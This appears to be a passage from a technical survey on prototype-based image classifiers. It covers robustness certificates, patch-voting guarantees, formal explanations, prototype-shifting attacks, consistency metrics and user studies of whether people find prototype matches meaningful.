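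Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, give a simpler certificate, meaning a proven bound on the change a classifier can withstand. It is (‖h − q‖ − ‖h − p‖)/2, where q is the nearest prototype of another class. It takes one extra operation after classification and works for many kinds of distance. For position 4 it gives 0.30, compared with the exact 0.32. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, prove that the boundary distance is always at least as large as this certificate. For a single pair of prototypes, this follows because the difference of squares equals (‖h − q‖ − ‖h − p‖) × (‖h − q‖ + ‖h − p‖), and the second factor is at least ‖p − q‖, since a path from p to q through h can't be shorter than the straight line.

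These certificates bound pixel changes directly if the prototypes are pictures and the classifier compares pixels. An assignment map compares feature vectors, so a bound on pixel changes also requires a limit on how much the backbone magnifies them. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) state in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that if the features never move more than L times as far as the pixels do, a label that stays the same under feature changes of up to ε also stays the same under pixel changes of up to ε/L. With L = 10, position 4's label would stay the same under pixel changes of up to 0.032. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is equivalent to changing one color value in one pixel by about 8 of its 255 steps.

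An ordinary backbone comes with no useful value of L, and computing the exact value is intractable even for two-layer networks. Khan and colleagues therefore add noise to each training picture and penalize the network when the features move too far. On handwritten digits, their prototype classifier kept about 53% accuracy when an attack could change every pixel by up to 0.20, while networks trained without the penalty almost completely failed. They point out that this measured accuracy is not a guarantee, because training checks only the noisy copies it draws. Demanding a smaller L doesn't automatically help, since it also pulls the prototypes closer together and shrinks ε.

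Another option is to measure the change in features from the start. Voráček and Hein certify a classifier for a perceptual distance, which compares two pictures through the unit-length feature vectors of a fixed network. According to Khan and colleagues, the classifier labeled 80.3% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and had a guarantee for 40.5%. But the guarantee covers pictures with similar feature vectors, which may not be the pictures that a person would find similar.

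### Votes that can't be overturned

Now suppose the labels at some positions are fixed and the other positions are free to vote for any class. Class c is certain to win if, for every rival class k,

fixed votes for c > fixed votes for k + free positions.

On a 7×7 grid, 25 fixed votes for one class are always enough to determine the prediction, because only 24 positions remain. The linear classifier has no such guarantee, because a single free position with a long enough feature vector can outweigh all the others.

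Most winning classes on the bird photographs probably have fewer than 25 votes, and then the positions that voted for the class are not enough. If class c has v votes, all of them fixed, the condition becomes

fixed positions that vote for neither c nor k > 49 − 2v.

Suppose woodpecker gets 14 votes, sparrow gets 10, and 25 other species get one each. For each rival, at least 22 fixed positions must vote for neither woodpecker nor that rival. The smallest set that guarantees the prediction has 37 positions, the 14 that vote for woodpecker and 23 of the single votes. A vote map for woodpecker would mark only the 14, which the other 35 positions could outvote. The 23 extra positions contain no evidence for woodpecker, but fixing them prevents their votes from going to a stronger rival.

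The size of the lead matters for a different guarantee, in which a few positions may change but nobody knows which. Each change can take a vote from the winner and give it to a rival, so the lead must be more than twice the number of changes. If the winner leads 14 to 10, one change cannot alter the prediction, but two could produce a tie.

*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models with Top-k Predictions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes both rules as standard defenses against adversarial patches, regions that an attacker can repaint at will. The defenses classify many pieces of a picture separately and count the results. In one example, four pieces vote for "panda" and one for "cat". A patch that touches the cat piece and one panda piece leaves three votes for panda and at most two for cat, but a patch that touches two panda pieces leaves two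 for panda and could give cat three. The rule that uses the patch's exact location can therefore certify pictures that the general rule can't.

### Explanations that guarantee the class

ProtoPNet and its relatives don't count labels, so guaranteeing their predictions requires limits on the similarity scores. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) define an abductive latent explanation as a set of facts about a picture's feature vectors such that any picture for which those facts hold must get the same prediction. A typical fact is the similarity between the feature vector at one position and one prototype.

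They illustrate the need for this with an invented network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins, using five prototypes.

| Prototype | Highest similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Royal wins by 115 to 47. ProtoPNet explains a prediction by showing the strongest matches, and the strongest one here is the royal beak. But another picture could have the same royal beak score and also score 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the emperor neck patch. Emperor would then win by 137 to 115, although the royal beak would still be the strongest match.

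Adding the second-strongest match repairs the explanation. If the royal beak scores 8, the neck patch scores 3 and everything else scores at most 3, royal still wins by 95 to 81 in the worst case. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs in the explanation because no weaker match can score higher than it does.

Listing matches from strongest to weakest doesn't take into account where the prototypes lie in feature space. Soria and colleagues also use geometry to limit the possible distances to other prototypes. If a feature vector is at distance 1 from the red-crown prototype (4, 3), and the wing prototype (0, 3) is 4 away from the crown, then the vector must be between 3 and 5 from the wing. Its similarity to the wing is therefore at most 0.11 on ProtoPNet's scale. Knowing two distances narrows the vector's possible positions further, because it must lie where two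 spheres meet. The program encloses this intersection in a ball, which shrinks or stays the same size with each further distance.

The search for an explanation has two passes:

1. Starting from nothing, the program adds one pair of a position and a prototype at a time, usually the closest pair left. After each addition, it updates the limits on all similarities. It then gives each rival class the most favorable values within those limits, and stops when the predicted class still beats every rival.
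2. It tries removing each pair in turn, and puts the pair back if the guarantee fails without it.

The result is minimal, meaning that no pair can be dropped, but a different, smaller set may exist. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, where the facts are the values of single features. It shows that with straight-line distance, a program can find a minimal set quickly, but finding the smallest one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large cases. The sets of Soria and colleagues are also minimal only relative to their limits on the similarities. These limits are loose, so the sets may include pairs that the true guarantee doesn't need.

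The same geometry means that a single distance can explain some k-means labels. If a feature vector is less than half as far from its prototype as that prototype is from its nearest neighboring prototype, the label is certain. For example, if a vector is 1 from the crown prototype and the nearest other prototype is 3 from the crown, the vector must be at least 2 from every other prototype. A guarantee for a vote map could therefore consist of one distance for each fixed position, at least where this condition holds. For a vote, only the distance to prototypes of other species would matter. Soria and colleagues tested prototype networks, not k-means labels, so it is unknown how often bird photographs meet this condition.

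### Other kinds of similarity

Many newer networks don't use straight-line distance. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several of them. For networks that compare directions, such as TesNet, it applies the same reasoning to angles, which are also the natural choice for feature vectors of unit length. In PIP-Net, the prototypes' shares at each position add up to one, so if one prototype has a share of 0.9, no other can have more than 0.1. For networks that describe each prototype as a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in all directions, the method converts the similarities back into distances.

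The table gives average results for the bird photographs. The third column gives the number of prototypes needed when the program lists the strongest matches first. The fifth gives the number of position-prototype pairs needed when the limits come from the triangle inequality.

| Network | Accuracy | Strongest matches needed | Time | Pairs needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 1.0 s | 1,950 | 214 s |
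| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 0.2 s | 893 | 7.5 s |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 1.0 s | does not apply | |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 2.1 s | timed out | |
| Bell-shaped prototypes | 81.4% | 95 | 0.3 s | timed out | |

Enclosing balls reduced ProtoPNet's explanations to 1,349 pairs but took about 41 minutes per picture on average. PIP-Net does well because most of its class weights are zero and none are negative, so few prototypes can affect any one comparison. Its average is 18, but the spread is wide, with a standard deviation of 38.

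### What a long explanation reveals

Nobody can read 314 matches, let alone 1,950 pairs. Soria and colleagues argue that these large counts tell us about the networks and aren't a defect of the method. If the ten displayed matches were enough to fix the class, the search would stop at ten. In their 2025 experiments, the search needed more than ten matches on average for six of seven datasets, all except handwritten digits. Their conclusion that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading goes too far, because an average can't show what share of explanations needed more than ten matches, and correctly classified cars averaged only 12.3. The criticism seems fair for birds, where even correct predictions needed 217 matches on average.

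Wrong predictions needed longer explanations, averaging 352 matches for birds and 141 for cars. With the triangle inequality, explanations of wrong predictions on birds needed all 98,000 pairs to guarantee the prediction. This resembles the narrow plurality, where a small lead means the set must include most of the grid. Soria and colleagues suggest using an explanation's length as a warning that a prediction is uncertain. The length would be worth computing for this only if it worked better than the gap between the two highest class scores, which takes almost no computation.

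The length of an explanation also depends on how tight the limits are. On photographs of flowers, Soria and colleagues needed 10,438 pairs for TesNet with the triangle inequality for angles and 187 with the counterpart of enclosing balls. The network was the same, so most of the pairs in the longer explanation were needed only because the limits were loose. A long explanation is evidence that a prediction depends on many matches only if tighter limits don't shorten it.

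### Fixed features are not fixed pixels

All the guarantees for sets of positions assume that the feature vectors at the fixed positions stay the same. Keeping the pixels under those positions the same doesn't guarantee this, because receptive fields extend far beyond a tile. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on a ResNet-50 by applying the linear classifier at each position separately and counting wrong answers. They attacked pictures from ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, with a patch covering 3% of the pixels, about one and a half tiles on a 7×7 grid. The share of positions with a wrong answer rose from 15.3% to 56.4%, or about 20 more positions on such a grid. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the share rose from 59.9% to 84.4%.

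To guarantee a vote count against changes in pixels, the program must treat every position whose receptive field touches the changed area as free. Xiang and colleagues give the largest number of positions that a square patch can reach in each direction:

positions reached = (patch width + field width − 1) / step between positions, rounded up.

In a ResNet-50 with receptive fields 483 pixels wide, any patch reaches the whole 7×7 grid, so all 49 votes could change and the prediction is not guaranteed. With receptive fields 33 pixels wide and a step of 8 pixels, a patch 32 pixels wide could reach 8 positions along each axis, or 64 of several hundred positions in total.

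Smaller fields make guarantees possible, but at lower accuracy. Xiang and colleagues combined a network whose fields are 17 pixels wide with a rule that ignores suspiciously strong regions. On ImageNette, this system classified 94.8% of unaltered pictures correctly and guaranteed the right answer for 83.0% against any square patch covering up to 3% of the pixels. On the full ImageNet, the figures were only 54.1% and 19.7%.

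## Do regions with the same label show the same thing?

When two regions carry the label of the same woodpecker prototype, a reader assumes that both show the pattern in the patch displayed beside the map. If they don't, the labels explain little, even if the vote is guaranteed. The assumption holds only if patches with similar feature vectors look alike to a person and patches that look alike have similar feature vectors. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet and found that both requirements can fail.

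### Invisible changes and compressed pictures

In their first experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues took a correctly classified bird photograph and a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as the head. They chose a target elsewhere in the photograph and altered the pixels around both places in 40 small steps. These changes raised the prototype's similarity to the target and lowered its similarity to the original place. No color value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. In one example, the head prototype then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, and the network still named the right species.

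To measure how often this works, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes in 200 correctly classified pictures. At least one moved in 99.5% of the pictures with a ResNet-18 and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. The success rate for individual prototypes may be lower, because a picture counted as a success if any one of the five moved.

Unlike the spatial misalignment attack, which changes only pixels outside the marked box, this one also changes the pixels at the match, so even a network with perfectly local features could fail.

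Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered pictures to the training set, cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also cut accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% for the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% for the ResNet-34.

The second experiment used JPEG compression instead of an attack. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed their training pictures to 20% quality, a barely visible difference that might also arise if the pictures came from different sources. When they showed the trained network an uncompressed picture of one of these species, the similarity to its best prototype dropped sharply, and other prototypes often ranked highest.

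A ResNet-34 correctly classified 82.1% of test pictures compressed in the same way as the training set, but only 46.1% of the original test pictures. If it still recognized about 82% of the pictures of species it had always seen uncompressed, it recognized only about 10% of the pictures of species it had seen compressed in training. It had evidently learned to use the compression to tell the two groups of species apart. A reader can't tell this from a displayed patch of wing, because they don't see the compression.

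Compressing a random half of the training pictures brought accuracy to 76.6% on the partly compressed test set and 77.7% on the original one. The similarities also became more stable, though some of the problem remained.

Neither experiment used k-means labels. An ordinary backbone has no special protection against such changes, so labels can probably move as well.

### Does a prototype stay on the same body part?

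In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) measured how consistently each prototype matches the same part of a bird. The bird dataset marks the locations of 15 parts, such as the back, breast and eye. For each prototype and each test picture of its species, they drew a 72-by-72-pixel box around the highest point of the enlarged similarity map and listed the parts inside.

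A prototype counts as consistent if its box contains the same part in at least 80% of the pictures. For a species with 30 pictures, the box must contain that part, such as the eye, in at least 24. The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that meet this threshold. The stability score is the percentage of cases in which the list of parts in the box stays exactly the same after the program adds random noise to the picture.

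The table gives the results with a ResNet-34. Deformable ProtoPNet uses prototypes made of several pieces that can shift relative to one another.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1% |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8% |
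| Revised ProtoPNet | 52.9 | 66.3 | 82.3% |
| Revised, with score aggregation | 67.5 | 69.9 | 83.6% |
| Revised, with score aggregation and feature alignment | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0% |

Only about 300 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes were consistent. Its consistency score ranged from 15.1 to 31.6 across five backbones, so Huang and colleagues are right that a few well-chosen examples are misleading. Noise designed to disturb the similarity maps led to the same conclusions as random noise.

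The last three rows show their improved network, which starts from a revised ProtoPNet. The revised version measures similarity by the dot product and pushes the prototypes of each class to be at right angles to each other. These fairly simple changes account for most of the gain in consistency.

Score aggregation changes the last layer so that each class score depends only on that class's prototypes, with positive weights. In the original ProtoPNet, a match with one species' prototype can count against another species. A wing prototype of the chipping sparrow therefore must not match the field sparrow's wing, although the two wings look almost the same.

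Feature alignment trains the network to give similar last-layer features to any two positions whose features are similar in an early layer. Early features depend on smaller areas of the image, so this should help the last layer preserve information about where things are.

A low value on either score may reflect a bad map instead of a bad prototype, because both scores locate a match with the enlarged similarity map, which can point to the wrong pixels. A prototype for red feathers would also fail if the red appeared on the crown in some pictures and on the belly in others, even though its meaning never changed. Stability requires an identical list of parts, so a box that shifts slightly and loses one part at its edge counts as unstable.

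Huang and colleagues also conclude that more accurate networks tend to have more consistent prototypes, but their results include an exception. A combination of five ProtoTrees, whose backbones were first trained on photographs of plants and animals, reached 87.2% accuracy with a consistency score of only 16.8. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that prototypes have stable meanings.

### Prototypes that collapse onto one another

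Labels also become less informative when several prototypes represent the same thing. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute this duplication to neural collapse, in which the features of a class shrink toward their mean late in training. If all the feature vectors of a class approach one point, so do its prototypes.

Their remedy, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), forces the prototypes of each class to be unit vectors at right angles to each other, so no two can point in the same direction. Each prototype also has a weight that training can reduce to exactly zero, which removes prototypes a class doesn't need. Two more terms in the training objective push each prototype to match a small area and keep the areas of different prototypes apart.

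AMP reached 88.4% accuracy and a consistency score of 76.8 on the birds, compared with 84.0% and 56.0 for ProtoPNet. Without the right-angle constraint, AMP's accuracy fell to 85.2% and its consistency to 65.0, both still above ProtoPNet's. ProtoPNet's consistency score of 56.0 is far above any that Huang and colleagues measured for it, so consistency scores from different papers aren't comparable.

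Jia and colleagues call the collapse a "geometric inevitability", which seems too strong. Neural collapse concerns the features that enter the linear classifier, which in an ordinary ResNet are averages over positions. Every picture of a species could have the average feature (3, 3) while half of its positions have features near (6, 0) and the other half near (0, 6). The positions would then still support two distinct prototypes even though the averages had collapsed.

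K-means rarely gives a class two identical centroids, because each centroid is the mean of a different group of vectors. But they can still be very close together if training has concentrated the class's features in a small region. Their labels would then divide the image according to trivial differences.

Gautam and colleagues measured the diversity of KMEx's prototypes, which are averages of features, by comparing each prototype with all the others. The score is near 0 if each prototype is similar only to itself and 1 if all are equally similar. KMEx scored 0.000 on six datasets and 0.026 on CelebA, a dataset of faces, while ProtoPNet scored between 0.12 and 0.72.

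But each model uses its own similarity measure, and KMEx's depends on the scale of the features. Two prototypes at distance 1 would have a similarity score of 0.84, but multiplying both vectors by ten would reduce it to almost 0. KMEx's scores are therefore weak evidence that its prototypes show different things.

A second test is more convincing because it uses information from outside the model. The faces in CelebA come with labels for 40 attributes, such as hair color or glasses. Gautam and colleagues counted how many of these attributes appeared among the training pictures nearest to the prototypes. For ProtoPNet, the count rose no higher than 32 with 12 or more prototypes. When they ran k-means on the same network's features, the count kept rising as they added prototypes.

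### What k-means labels depend on

K-means can divide the same feature vectors differently depending on its starting centers. Suppose four patches have the feature vectors (0, 0), (0, 2), (3, 0) and (3, 2), where the first number is redness and the second is roughness. If k-means starts with the centers (0, 0) and (3, 0), it separates the red patches from the rest, and the squared distances to the centroids add up to 4. If it starts with (0, 0) and (0, 2), it separates the rough patches from the smooth ones, and the total is 9. The second run stops there because every patch is already nearest to its own centroid. The same two labels therefore separate patches by redness in one run and by roughness in the other.

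The usual remedy is to run k-means several times and keep the result with the lowest total, which here is the division by color. That choice depends on how the features are scaled. Doubling the texture values raises the total for the division by color to 16 but leaves the total for the division by texture at 9, so the division by texture is now the one to keep. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair acknowledge that their maps vary with the starting centers. They suggest hierarchical clustering, which gives the same result every time but takes much longer because its running time grows with the square of the number of positions. The variation may be modest in practice, since k-means prototypes were quite stable in the comparison by Fel, Boutin and colleagues.

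The number of clusters also affects which regions share a label. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair found that three clusters were enough to separate the hair from the flowers in a portrait. With ten clusters, the upper and lower flowers had different labels. Either map can be useful, but a reader of the ten-cluster map might conclude that the network treats the two groups of flowers as different things.

Their object-matching test, which clusters each picture separately, shows how large the effect can be. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a segment matched an object.

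| Backbone and pictures | 3 clusters | 5 clusters | 7 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S trained on ImageNet, VOC07 | 62.0 | 68.7 | 66.0 |
| ViT-S trained on ImageNet, COCO20k | 53.6 | 64.1 | 66.1 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, VOC07 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 44.1 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, COCO20k | 45.4 | 57.3 | 60.0 |
| ViT-S with random weights, VOC07 | 52.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 |

Going from five clusters to seven lowered the ResNet-50's score by 17 points on VOC07 but raised it by almost three on COCO20k. On VOC07, the trained ViT-S beat the untrained one by 23.5 points with five clusters but by only 9.4 with three. A paper that reports results for only one number of clusters can therefore make a backbone look much better or worse.

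### Centroids that no patch matches, and prototypes that no picture uses

A centroid is an average, so it may not resemble any real patch. When the patches are divided by texture, the centroid of the smooth patches is (1.5, 0), halfway between a red patch and one that isn't red. A program that illustrates this prototype with a single training patch has to pick one of the two, and a reader would wrongly think the color is part of the prototype's meaning.

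KMEx illustrates each prototype with the nearest training picture. Gautam and colleagues justify this by arguing that k-means is unlikely to put a centroid far from the data. That is reasonable for compact clusters, but it doesn't rule out clusters that mix different kinds of patches. Showing several patches from each cluster, with their distances from the centroid, would make mixed clusters easier to recognize. ProtoPNet moves each prototype onto a real patch, so the prototype matches the patch shown, but one patch still doesn't show which of its features matter.

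Some prototypes are also never the nearest one to any training picture. Gautam and colleagues call these prototypes ghosted. The share of ProtoPNet's prototypes that were ghosted ranged from 16% on a set of sketches to 70% on the faces, and was 61% on digits. KMEx had no ghosted prototypes on any of the seven datasets.

The comparison makes ProtoPNet look worse than it should. Gautam and colleagues describe ghosted prototypes as never used for prediction, which is true of KMEx because only the nearest prototype determines the class. But ProtoPNet's class score includes every prototype's similarity, so a prototype can affect the score without ever being the nearest.

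KMEx's perfect result may not carry over to labels for single positions. When k-means runs on one class, every centroid normally has some vectors assigned to it. After the program pools the centroids of all classes, those vectors may be nearer to another class's centroid. This risk should grow with the number of prototypes, and Gautam and colleagues report that KMEx's ghosting score on STL-10 got worse as they added more. Position-level methods use ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and many of these prototypes may describe similar backgrounds.

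### Several owners for the same sky

Gautam and colleagues found that some prototypes in the patch version of KMEx show background, and took this as a sign that the network had learned to use background cues. But k-means clusters every position in the training pictures, including the sky, without using the classifier's weights, so it would produce sky prototypes even if the classifier ignored the sky.

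ProtoPNet has background prototypes too, although some apparent background matches come from enlarging the similarity map. Chen and colleagues proposed removing background prototypes after training, according to Schlinge and colleagues. Removing them is harder to justify for an assignment map, because a sky position would then take the label of the next nearest prototype, perhaps one that shows a gray wing.

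Clustering each class separately causes the more serious problem. If many species appear against the sky, many of them will have a sky prototype, and these prototypes may be nearly identical. No published experiment has measured how often this happens with k-means prototypes, so what follows is inference.

Suppose the woodpecker's sky prototype is (5.00, 1.00) and the sparrow's is (5.02, 1.00). A sky position with the feature vector (5.02, 1.30) has a squared distance of 0.0904 from the first and 0.0900 from the second. The sparrow gets a full vote even though the difference is only 0.0004, and lowering the position's first feature by just over 0.01 would give the vote to the woodpecker.

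These votes are unlikely to spread evenly across the species, because neighboring patches of clear sky have nearly the same feature vector and will often fall on the same side of the boundary. Thirty sky positions could then give one species thirty votes based on a single, very weak piece of evidence.

B4's accuracy on the birds shows that background votes don't usually cause wrong classifications. One possible reason is that the feature vector at a sky position can also depend on the bird. Positions in the sky around a woodpecker may then correctly vote for woodpecker, but a reader of the map would wrongly conclude that the sky identifies the species.

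ProtoPNet's training pushes positions away from the prototypes of other classes, which should reduce duplicates. K-means has no term that does this. Results from Huang and colleagues hint at the effect of separating classes less strongly. With a ResNet-34, the average prototype had about 4 close neighbors from other classes (prototypes with a cosine similarity above 0.6). Score aggregation, which stops matches from counting against other classes, raised this to 8.5. Those neighbors may show similar wings as well as similar skies. It is reasonable for two sparrows to share a wing pattern, but this becomes a problem when a program must assign the whole pattern to one of them.

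A graded vote would remove most of the problem. If each prototype receives a share proportional to e^(−d²), where d is its distance from the feature vector, the sparrow gets 50.01% of the sky vote and the woodpecker 49.99%. A crown position with the feature vector (3, 3), at squared distances of 1 and 9 from prototypes of two species, would still give the nearer one 99.97%. A program could also merge near-identical prototypes and mark each merged prototype as belonging to several classes. Either change would alter the class scores as well as the map, so accuracy would need retesting.

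### Do people agree with the matches?

User studies directly test whether prototype matches make sense to people. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, covering ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two kinds of heat map. They hid species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. With ProtoPNet's explanations, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. In another task, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to choose the correct one. For pictures that the network had classified correctly, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, which is better than the 25% expected from guessing but worse than the 71.2% they achieved with Grad-CAM, a plain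 heat map.

Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to its matching region. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the network's similarity scores. Kim and colleagues found no significant agreement for ProtoPNet either, but that result is less clear because its p-values match what a comparison of only ten ranks would give, which could easily miss a moderate relationship.

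Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that people use rating scales differently and that ProtoPNet's boxes cover more than the match. In their own study, they outlined the area where the similarity map was above 70%. Instead of asking for ratings, they showed participants two pairs of patches and asked which pair showed similar things, with "both" and "none" as options. Participants had to pass a test before taking part, and hidden check questions caught careless answers.

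The study covered birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their relatives. A separate experiment tested whether a single prototype marked a recognizable and relevant part.

| Method | Prototype acceptable by itself | Match judged similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
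| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |

Participants accepted nearly all of TesNet's prototypes but fewer than half of its matches, so a clear prototype does not guarantee a clear match. The true acceptance rates may be somewhat higher, because the instructions also asked participants to pick the closer pair, and some may have picked one when they should have chosen "both".

ACE is the most relevant method because it also groups features by clustering. In the experiment, people saw two patches from the same ACE cluster, which is much like seeing two regions with the same label. They judged the patches similar in only 30.6% of cases. But ACE cuts the segments out before it computes their features, so k-means labels from whole pictures could do better or worse.

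Davoodi and colleagues also asked people to predict the network's answer from its ten strongest matches. With ProtoPNet, people were right 96.0% of the time, but they could do well without comparing any patches. Each prototype came with a number for its class, and the study used only pictures for which those ten matches were enough to reproduce the network's answer, so participants could choose the most frequent number. A vote map with class names on its segments would be just as easy to read, even if segments with the same label looked nothing alike.
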